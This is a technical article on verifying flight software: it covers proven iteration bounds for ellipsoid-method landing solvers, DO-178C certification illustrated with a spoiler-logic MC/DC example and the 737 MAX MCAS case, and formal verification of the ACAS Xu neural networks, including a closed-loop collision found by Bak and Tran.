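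The formula comes from considering a copy of the feasible set, shrunk towards the optimal point by the factor ε/V. Because the problem is convex, every point in the copy has an objective value within ε of the optimum. The copy contains a ball of radius rε/V, so once the ellipsoid has less volume than that ball, the method must have discarded some point of the copy. That point is feasible, so an objective cut removed it, and the centre of the ellipsoid at that iteration was feasible with an objective value no higher than the point's. The stored answer is therefore within ε of the optimum. Volume grows with the nth power of the radius, so the method has to reduce the volume by a factor of (RV/(rε))ⁿ, which takes N iterations at the guaranteed rate.

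With R/r = 100 and V/ε = 1,000, the logarithm is about 11.5. The bound is then about 2,533 iterations for 10 unknowns and about 232,600 for 100. Greater accuracy adds far fewer iterations, since halving ε adds only about 150 for 10 unknowns. Total computation grows even faster with the number of unknowns than the iteration bound does, because each iteration also updates an n × n matrix.

### Why not an interior-point method?

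Most modern solvers use interior-point methods. These replace the constraints with a barrier, an added penalty that rises to infinity at the edge of the feasible set, and follow a path through the interior to the optimum. They typically need a few dozen iterations, each of which solves a system of linear equations.

Cohen and colleagues knew the ellipsoid method was an unusual choice. They accepted its slowness because earlier work by the same group had found it very hard to guarantee the numerical accuracy of interior-point methods. An ellipsoid update needs little more than multiplications, additions, a square root and a division, so a person can trace its rounding errors.

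The barrier also makes the code harder to verify. In *Credible Autocoding of Convex Optimization Algorithms*, Wang, Jobredeaux and colleagues (2014) wrote the convergence proof of an interior-point method into its code as annotations. The invariant involves a logarithm, but nearly all code analysers of the time handled only linear properties. They annotated their example by hand, treated the program's numbers as exact real numbers, and left automatic checking of the implementation to future work.

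Four years later, Davy, Feron and colleagues (2018), in *Experiments in Verification of Linear Model Predictive Control*, produced the first formal proof of interior-point code. Their tool generated C code for linear programs together with its contracts, and provers checked the result automatically. To guarantee that the program ends, they replaced the usual open-ended loop with one whose number of passes is computed in advance. However, they ignored rounding and assumed several theorems about the barrier as axioms, because proving those theorems would have required formalizing calculus. Cohen and colleagues extended this approach to second-order cone programs, the class that includes the landing problem, and added an analysis of rounding.

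### One bound for every starting state

A controller that replans solves a slightly different problem in each cycle, because the vehicle has moved. The feasible set, r, R and V all change with the vehicle's state, so a bound computed for one cycle might be wrong for the next.

Cohen and colleagues solve this by assuming that the state vector x has length at most r₀. When the constraints are linear, the state affects only their limits, shifting them by Qx, where Q is a fixed matrix. No entry of Qx can be larger than r₀ times the length of the matching row of Q. Tightening each limit by its bound gives a set that lies inside every feasible set, and loosening each limit by the same amount gives a set that contains them all. The engineer takes r from the tightened set and R from the loosened one, and the resulting N holds for all states of length at most r₀. If the tightened set is empty, r₀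 has to be smaller. To compute r when there are cone constraints, the engineer first replaces them with stricter linear ones.

While the vehicle is within r₀, a feasible plan always exists, so the solver never has to report that there is none. But the proof does not show that the vehicle will stay within r₀.

### Rounding errors

The contracts state exact equalities, for instance that a result equals the length of a vector. These hold for real numbers but generally not for floating-point numbers, which in double precision keep about 16 significant digits. In the ellipsoid method, rounding could make an ellipsoid narrowly exclude the optimal point, and every later cut would then search the wrong region.

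The remedy is to enlarge each computed ellipsoid by a factor λ, slightly above 1, so that it certainly contains the exact one. The required λ depends on how elongated the ellipsoids can become. If the cuts keep coming from the same direction, the ratio of the longest axis to the shortest grows exponentially. The modified program therefore shortens the longest half-axis whenever it exceeds 2R√(n+1), without losing any feasible point of the current ellipsoid. It doesn't need to adjust the shortest half-axis, because once that falls below rε/V the method has already found an acceptable answer. Together these limits keep the ratio below 8RV√(n+1)/(rε), and Cohen and colleagues use this bound to calculate a safe λ before the program runs.

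This analysis, which the paper calls "purely manual", contains a mistake. Enlarging an ellipsoid by a factor of λ in all n directions multiplies its volume by λⁿ, as the paper's own volume formula implies, but the derivation uses λ^(n/2). The paper therefore underestimates how much the enlargement slows the method down.

### The helicopter example

The test case was a laboratory helicopter with two motors, mounted on a stand so that it could only rise, pitch and travel in a circle. The controller had to land it from an elevation of 25 degrees without touching the ground on the way. It planned over six points in time, half a second apart. The user describes the problem in a short text file, from which a code generator produces the C program and its contracts. Frama-C then checks each generated program separately, so nobody has to trust the generator. The proof still succeeds if the text file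 describes the helicopter incorrectly.

For states up to r₀ = 27, Cohen and colleagues found r = 8.06, R = 322 and V = 162, and they chose ε = 0.25. These values give a bound of 5,528 iterations, which implies 16 unknowns. They raised the bound to 6,817 by using λ = 1.0007 to absorb rounding. With the correct exponent, the bound would be about 8,890. In tests with a simulated helicopter, the code took about 0.2 seconds per solution on a desktop processor, so even 8,890 iterations would fit into the half-second cycle.

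A second discrepancy is in the simulated flight, which starts at 25 degrees of elevation and 15 degrees of travel, with all other state variables at zero. If the state is in degrees, as the other limits suggest, the starting state's length is about 29, slightly more than the radius of 27 within which the bound holds. Neither discrepancy would have endangered the helicopter, but both are in parts of the work that no tool checked.

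The method does not scale to rocket landings. The Mars problem with 55 grid points has roughly 220 unknowns and would need over a million iterations at the ratios used above. Extrapolating from the helicopter's run time gives more than an hour for one solution.

### Faster solvers with proven time limits

Most interior-point software uses a heuristic by Sanjay Mehrotra that is very fast in practice. *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (2025) points out that nobody has proved a limit on how many iterations it needs, and that it diverges on some examples. Programmers usually stop the solver after a maximum number of iterations. Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, call this "cheating", because the answer may still be far from optimal.

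Their own interior-point solver always takes the same number of iterations for a given problem size and accuracy:

N = ⌈ln((n+1)/ε) / −ln(1 − 0.414213/√(n+1))⌉

Here n counts the constraints, and the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶ this gives 438 iterations. The figure of 232,600 is about 530 times larger, though the comparison is loose because n and ε have different meanings in the two formulas and an interior-point iteration takes more computation. The solver also detects infeasible problems within the same number of iterations. It handles linear and quadratic programs, but not the cone constraints of the landing problem. The proof covers the algorithm but not the C code.

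Wikner, Arnström and Axehill (2026), in *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC*, found an upper limit on how long an actual program takes to run on an actual chip. Their solver controls a 29-gram quadcopter 500 times a second, so it must finish each solution within 2,000 microseconds. An analysis program divides the possible states into regions in which the solver takes exactly the same steps, and the engineers then time the solver on one state from each region. On a set of states based on flight data, the slowest solution took 1,375 microseconds. On a larger set, some solutions missed the deadline. Testing about 1.2 million randomly chosen states from that larger set did not find the worst case, which is a good reason not to rely on random tests for timing.

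The result is not a complete proof. Wikner and colleagues relaxed some of the method's assumptions because the drone runs a real-time operating system, and they did not account for the chip's limited precision. They also compiled the code with a setting that allows the compiler to reorder arithmetic, which would complicate any analysis of rounding.

### Proofs written by AI

Proofs about software used to take experts years to write, but AI has greatly reduced the work. Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, reports that an AI agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that share memory. Fountoulakis and colleagues cite a 43-million-line mathematical proof that AI agents, directed by people, completed in 24 days. Labour is probably no longer the main reason flight solvers lack machine-checked proofs.

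AI has written proofs about control software, but there seems to be no public example yet of it doing so for the solvers that software uses. The closest case is the automated workflow described in *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), in which AI agents read a program, write specifications for it and prove theorems in Lean, whose proofs a computer checks. Across three codebases, the workflow produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), language models turned written requirements for nine aerospace control components into assertions in C, and a conventional tool checked the code against them. If a model writes a wrong assertion, the tool can produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

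For optimization, most of the new proofs cover the theorem but not the code that implements it. *CLASSO* (2026) includes a Lean proof of its solver's theory, which explicitly excludes floating-point arithmetic and the program itself. *FOMTools* extends to C code written by an AI agent, but it only tests that code on sampled inputs.

One reason for the gap is that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, contains little numerical analysis. Fountoulakis and colleagues found that only 13 of its roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas concern the subject. They are now building a Lean library that includes the theory of rounding errors, which Cohen and colleagues had to work through by hand.

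Code that was proved correct has already flown, though for a simpler task than the solver's. NASA's Langley Research Center flew drones with monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (2026), a tool proved the monitors' generated C code correct, while the evidence that they would not crash or exceed their time and memory limits came from randomized tests and measurements.

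## How airliner software is approved under DO-178C

To approve airliner software, aviation authorities ask the developer to satisfy a list of objectives and keep the evidence. They do not ask for a machine-checked proof. The list is in DO-178C, which RTCA, an American standards body, published in December 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, issued an equivalent document, ED-12C, a month later. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with the airworthiness rules. A developer who chooses it must satisfy every objective for the software's level.

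The process is easiest to follow with a simple function, such as raising an airliner's ground spoilers. These panels on top of the wings rise after touchdown and cut lift, putting the aircraft's weight on its wheels so the brakes can grip. If the software raised them fifty feet above the runway, the aircraft would drop.

### From hazard to software level

Before anyone writes code, engineers list what each aircraft function could do wrong and how bad the result would be. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that a function that acts wrongly, or when it should not, is often more dangerous than one that stops working. For example, an aircraft needs more runway if its spoilers stay down after landing, but it may crash if they rise in the air.

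The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts these failure conditions by severity. A catastrophic one would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous one might kill or seriously injure a few, or overload the pilots so badly that nobody could rely on them. A major one significantly reduces safety margins, and a minor one reduces them slightly. The more severe the condition, the rarer it must be. A catastrophic condition must be so improbable that nobody expects it in the service life of all aircraft of the type, which means about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. In addition, no single failure may cause it.

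Rushby explains the one-in-a-billion figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, there are 100 such conditions. For none of them to occur in ten million hours, each has to occur less than about once in a billion hours. Modern fleets are much larger and fly more, but the figure has stayed the same.

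The severity of the worst failure the software could cause determines its level. *DO-178C Guidance*, from Rapita Systems, a company that sells software-testing tools, gives the number of objectives at each level. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Allowed frequency of that effect, per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
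|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | about 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | about 10⁻³ or less | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | no limit | 0 | 0 |

The frequencies apply to events on the aircraft, such as spoilers rising in flight. DO-178C sets no failure rate for the software itself. The spoiler software is level A, so its developer must satisfy 71 objectives.

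### From requirement to tested code

The developer first writes high-level requirements, for example that the software shall raise the spoilers only when the pilot has armed them and at least one main landing gear is on the ground. Low-level requirements add enough detail to write code from, such as which sensor signals to read, how often, and what to do when one fails. Every low-level requirement must trace up to a high-level one and down to the lines of code that implement it.

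DO-178C calls a software requirement derived if it does not come directly from a higher-level requirement. For example, a programmer may decide that the wheel signal must last a tenth of a second before the software accepts it, so that an electrical glitch cannot raise the spoilers. This requirement goes back to the engineers who did the hazard analysis, because a delay that makes sense to a programmer may matter on a short, wet runway.

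Reviewers then compare the low-level requirements with the high-level ones, and the code with the low-level requirements. Testers write their tests from the requirements rather than the code, because a test based on the code cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot. The tests include abnormal inputs, such as a wheel sensor that flickers.

When the tests pass, the developer measures how much of the code they ran, which is called *structural coverage*. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose and should be removed. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that tests based on requirements can show that the software does what it should, but not that it does nothing else. Structural coverage helps reveal code that meets no requirement, because the tests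 probably won't have run it.

The required test coverage gets stricter from level C to level A. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The spoiler decision has three conditions:

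raise = armed and (left wheels down or right wheels down)

| Test | Armed | Left wheels down | Right wheels down | Raise spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot armed the spoilers, and their outcomes differ. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the left wheels in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the right wheels. Together, the four tests achieve MC/DC. Test 1 alone would execute the statement that raises the spoilers, and tests 1 and 2 would satisfy level B's coverage requirement even if the programmer had left out the right wheels.

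A tester could try all eight combinations of three conditions. But the number of combinations doubles with each added condition, while MC/DC generally requires only one more test than there are conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues report that some decisions in real level A software have more than 36 conditions. With 36 independent inputs, 37 tests can be enough for MC/DC, while testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations would take nearly 22 years at 100 per second.

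Using fewer tests makes it easier to miss a mistake. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(armed and left wheels down) or right wheels down". This code gives the right answer in all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it. Yet it raises the spoilers whenever the right wheels are down, whether or not the spoilers are armed. The developer would find the mistake only with a further test, for the requirement that unarmed spoilers stay down when all the wheels are on the ground. Full coverage is therefore weak evidence when the tests are poor.

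Rushby notes that MC/DC, besides making testing thorough, forces developers to write detailed requirements and exposes unreachable code. Tests that come from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. DO-178B, the previous edition, did not spell out these purposes, and a developer who proposed a substitute for MC/DC could easily preserve only one of them.

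### What a proof can replace

Four companion documents to DO-178C cover newer techniques. DO-330 deals with software tools, DO-331 with model-based development, DO-332 with object-oriented programming and DO-333 with formal methods. Formal methods include machine-checked proofs like the one Cohen and colleagues wrote for their solver.

Under DO-333, a developer can use proof in place of reviews and many of the tests. For the spoilers, a prover could check the code against its low-level requirement for every combination of inputs, which would also catch the misplaced brackets. According to Rushby, the mathematical model has to represent the software conservatively, and the method of analysis has to be sound, meaning that it may raise false alarms but must not miss an error. Combining proofs with tests is awkward, and for some purposes the developer has to choose one or the other.

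Developers who use proof must still run the software on the actual flight computer. A proof about source code usually leaves out the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions and can introduce errors. Qualifying a compiler is onerous and developers seldom do it, which is one reason DO-178C requires so much testing of the compiled program. The helicopter solver might also fail the requirement for a conservative model, because its contracts do not account for rounding.

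### Why software has no failure probability of its own

Engineers can measure how often a valve or a sensor breaks and use these rates to calculate how often a whole system will fail. Software, by contrast, does not wear out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, observe that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that any fault is present from the start. A faulty program's failures still look random, because flights produce varying inputs and only some trigger the fault. Software therefore has a failure rate in principle, but nobody can measure one as low as the rules would require.

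Suppose the software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 percent confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that software with exactly that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of surviving it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

T = ln(20)/10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

One test computer would need about 342,000 years to complete the testing. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. If the tests revealed a fault and the developer repaired it, the count would start again, because the earlier hours were run on a different version of the program.

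One shortcut Butler and Finelli considered was to extrapolate from how a program's reliability improves as programmers remove bugs. In an experiment they cite, the chance that a program failed on a given input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program had only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, and finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years.

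Another shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions check each other. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, and they failed independently, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult case. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the experiments with multiple versions give reason to doubt that the versions fail independently.

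Under the FAA's system-safety guidance, developers may use a disciplined process to minimize errors when a system is too complex to test exhaustively. The process must be more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse consequences. However, Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though not in general, and that a developer who merely follows a standard in such a case may miss a chance to reduce risk.

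There is still something odd about this arrangement. The rules demand lower failure rates for more severe failures, but what a developer supplies at the higher levels is more evidence of correctness. Why should one lead to the other? Rushby's answer, which builds on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, is to think about the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Then

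P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect, and rely on extensive random testing to keep the probability that it will fail small. Aviation authorities in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so safety depends entirely on the probability that the software is imperfect, which more evidence of correctness reduces.

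Rushby also tries to estimate how small the chance of imperfection is. Known incidents suggest that recent airliner software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. If the testing of complete aircraft keeps the second factor below one in a thousand, level A would leave roughly a one in ten thousand chance that the software is imperfect. Rushby acknowledges that this is a rough estimate with several guesses in it, but it suggests that the good record of airliner software is partly due to testing for which developers claim no credit under DO-178.

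### Process and safety

Critics of DO-178C say that it assures the process of writing software, not the safety of the result. In Rushby's version of this criticism, the committees that wrote the standard presumably had reasons to think that its objectives make software safe, but they never wrote the whole argument down. An unusual system could therefore satisfy every objective and still be unsafe, and the danger could go unnoticed because the developer only has to show that the evidence meets the standard.

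Defenders reply by pointing to the service record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no one had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. Software had also prevented many crashes by making ground-proximity warnings possible. These warnings had largely ended accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground, which used to cause half of all aviation deaths. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, still report no commercial crash attributed to a failure of software approved under DO-178.

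This is an impressive record, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to the standard. A few experienced companies write most airliner software, new aircraft resemble old ones, and investigators study every accident. Rushby concludes that the approach works but that nobody knows exactly how well or why.

According to Rushby, essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements, and none from programming errors. The DO-178C process seems very good at making code match its requirements, but less good at finding out whether the requirements are right.

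### Correct code for a hazardous requirement

The Boeing 737 MAX showed this. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

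In a September 2019 safety recommendation report, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's hazard analysis, which had classified an unintended activation of MCAS as major. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so this classification allowed Boeing to make MCAS rely on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the stabilizer's movement and quickly counter it. It tested this assumption by moving the stabilizer in a simulator, but did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to sort out several apparent problems at once.

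The MCAS code did what Boeing had specified, including activating again after the pilots had corrected the trim. In its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed the single sensor and the assumptions about pilots among the contributing factors. It also listed a fault in the display software, which was separate from MCAS. The display software should have shown the pilots an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but it did so only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which the Lion Air aircraft lacked.

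The claim that no crash is due to DO-178 software therefore depends on what counts as a software failure. It holds if the term means code that departs from its requirements and causes a crash by itself. In Rushby's terms, software is correct if it meets its requirements as written, and perfect if it meets the requirements it should have had. Only perfection matters to passengers, and MCAS was correct but not perfect.

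Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, activates only once per event, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA also revised its guidance on hazard analysis in 2024, following a law Congress passed in 2020. The guidance now puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. Manufacturers should work with pilots and human-factors specialists to verify that pilots will recognize a failure and can act in time. But once the warning seems recognizable and the workload acceptable, the analysis may still assume that the pilots respond successfully, because the FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a crew error.

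### A neural network in the same process

Suppose engineers replace the spoiler logic with a small neural network, perhaps to recognize touchdown more reliably when the aircraft bounces. Its four inputs are height, wheel speed, and the load on the left and right landing gear. The network has two layers of ten neurons each and 171 parameters, mostly weights. It raises the armed spoilers when its output is above zero.

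The hazard analysis does not change, since spoilers that rise in flight are just as dangerous whatever raises them, so the software is still level A. Configuration control works as before. The parameters are a file of 171 fixed numbers, and an inspector can check that the aircraft carries the same file that the engineers tested. The running time of this kind of network is also easy to bound.

The developer can also show that the flight computer applies the network's parameters correctly. The low-level requirements would state the network's formula and list its parameters, and testers would compare the computer's outputs with those of the original network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that moving a network to the flight computer can introduce subtle differences, because engineers train networks on powerful computers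 with tools that may not suit an aircraft. A proof under DO-333 could cover this step too.

None of this shows that the 171 numbers are correct. As with the throttle limit in the earlier landing example, no single weight implements a requirement such as keeping the spoilers down above ten feet. The developer could declare the weights low-level requirements and trace the code to them, which would make the paperwork look complete. But a reviewer who asked why the 37th weight is −0.48 would learn only that training produced it.

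The aviation industry recognized this problem early. In 2021, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE assessed whether existing standards were compatible with machine learning in a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The committee's later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), lists three differences between conventional engineering and machine learning. Conventional engineering starts from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models, while machine learning starts from data. People design conventional software so that others can understand and audit it, but they cannot directly understand the design of a complex learned model. Finally, conventional source code can be traced to its intended function, unlike the low-level design that a machine produces. Bezzecchi and colleagues,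 who also summarize the statement, list further concerns, including whether the training data are sufficient and how to detect unintended behaviour.

Structural coverage helps detect unintended behaviour in conventional software, but it is almost meaningless for a neural network. The network's code consists of loops that multiply, add, and replace negative sums with zero, and a single input passes through all of them. The only decision inside the network is whether a sum is negative, and among twenty neurons one input will usually produce both negative and non-negative sums. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore note that one test case can reach 100 percent coverage. In the spoiler example, a second test would cover the final choice between raising the panels and leaving them down.

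If a programmer had added an extra rule to the conventional code, such as raising the spoilers at one particular wheel speed, the coverage measurement would probably have revealed a branch that no test had entered. A network can learn the same bad rule without any extra branch, because the rule is spread over weights that every test uses.

Requirements-based tests remain useful, but each one provides less evidence about the network than it would about conventional code. When conventional code sends a range of inputs through the same simple branch, a few well-chosen tests can represent that range. In the network, each combination of active and inactive neurons gives a different formula. A network with this layout can have up to about 149,000 such formulas, and a landing at a slightly different speed may use one that no test has reached. The three-billion-hour limit applies to the network as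 it does to other software, so more testing cannot supply the missing evidence at level A.

The FAA has agreed with one company, Collins Aerospace, on how to approve a neural network at level D. Collins built a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins described the network, its intended operating conditions, the training data and the test results, and the FAA accepted this kind of evidence as a means of compliance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the network still had to meet the normal requirements for its level.

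Level D requires tests of the high-level requirements, but it doesn't require tests of the low-level requirements or structural coverage, and the source code is not part of the approved design data. Level D therefore leaves out most of the objectives that are only a formality for a neural network. All of them apply at level A, so the developer of the learned spoiler controller would need some other way to show what the network does between the tested inputs.

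## ACAS Xu: checking neural networks that replace a lookup table

Formal verification can prove that a neural network has a property for every input in a range, including untested ones. Researchers have repeatedly tested verification methods on the same 45 small networks, which engineers trained to replace the lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### A table too large for the aircraft

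ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems meant to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on all large commercial aircraft. Once a second, it issues one of five advisories to its own aircraft (the ownship): clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The choice depends on seven quantities. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

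The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They scored every advisory in advance at every point on a grid of states. In flight, the system only has to look up the scores and issue the advisory with the best score.

The grid has so many points that the scores take up hundreds of gigabytes, according to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Even after the designers thinned out the ACAS Xu table by a factor of about 180, it exceeded 2 GB, while a current flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 MB of memory. Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the scores, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and returns five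 scores, and the lowest marks the best advisory. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, and all 45 together need less than 3 MB.

These networks are an early research prototype, so a fault in them is not necessarily a fault in the ACAS Xu defined by the December 2020 industry standard. They make a good test case because the table gives the right answer at every grid point, and few learned controllers have such a reference. The networks' behavior between grid points still has to be checked.

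### Checking a network case by case

Like the spoiler network, these networks replace negative sums with zero, a function called a ReLU. A neuron is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. Each combination of on and off neurons reduces the network to a linear formula, so a standard solver can determine whether any input in the stated range violates the property. A verifier searches the possible combinations for such an input, called a counterexample. The property holds if none of them contains one.

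With 300 neurons, each on or off, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Verifiers are practical because they can rule out most combinations without checking them individually.

A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and it computes

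a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1.2. Neither a nor b can exceed 1, so y cannot exceed 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the property. The verifier therefore splits on the first neuron:

- If the first neuron is on, x lies between 0 and 1. Then −x is never positive, so the second neuron must be off. This leaves y = x, which is at most 1.
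- If the first neuron is off, x lies between −1 and 0. Then a is zero and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

The property holds. Two neurons have four on/off combinations, but the verifier needed to check only two cases, because fixing the first neuron's state also determined the second's. If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.9, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

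Tighter bounds can make even this split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and the graph of max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 because x cancels, so y is at most 1. The looser bound treated a and b as independent, so it allowed both to equal 1 at once, which is impossible. The lines avoid this because both are written in terms of the same x.

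### Verification times since 2017

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It temporarily allows a neuron's output not to match its input, and repairs mismatches as it searches. It splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases for a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times. After it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, bounds on the neurons' values often determined whether each of the rest was on or off.

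Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. These are the ones they describe in most detail:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
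| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Both hold | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5.4 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |

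Three more properties, each of a single network, also held. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing in all.

The two kinds of failure in the table had different causes. The 35 networks that sometimes gave "clear of conflict" the worst score behaved acceptably, because they tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, so the property itself was wrong. The failure after "weak left" was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also shown it, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. Even where the ten properties hold, they establish little about how the networks behave in most of the situations they cover.

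The same ten properties are now a routine test in an annual competition for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 186 ACAS Xu checks with a limit of 116 seconds each. The best tools now use straight-line bounds like those in the example, compute them for whole layers on graphics processors, and split only where the bounds are too loose. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition, or 94 percent. Vibecheck came second with 3,108; two people had an AI coding agent write it over two months. The competition has also grown, from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 tools in 2026.

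### Correct advisories and unsafe flight

All ten properties concern a single run of one network. One of them guarantees that the ownship will get a turn advisory when an intruder is dead ahead, but not that the turn will avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property because it depends on how the aircraft moves and on every advisory that follows.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions. To make the task as easy as possible for the networks, they assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an ownship that follows every advisory immediately and exactly. A system that fails under these conditions is very unlikely to be safe under harder ones.

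Their method rounds the state of the two aircraft to a grid before running a network. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so a computer can simply run the network on each one. The search then works backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all collision states into small cells. A collision here means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. The first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 cells.
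2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the turn the ownship was making.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which a network would have commanded that turn.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no flight can end in that cell. If the search gets back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path to a collision.

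A path found this way might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and searched again. They usually found a real collision in less than a minute.

In one of them, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. They are at the same altitude, about 61,500 feet (19 km) apart. The ownship has already left the intruder's path, and for the first seven seconds the advisory is "clear of conflict". Then the system commands a weak right turn and keeps the ownship turning right, with a few strong turns near the end. After about a minute, the aircraft are 254 feet apart. The starting positions and speeds imply that the intruder would have passed more than 4,000 feet away if the ownship had flown straight on, so the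 collision-avoidance system caused this collision.

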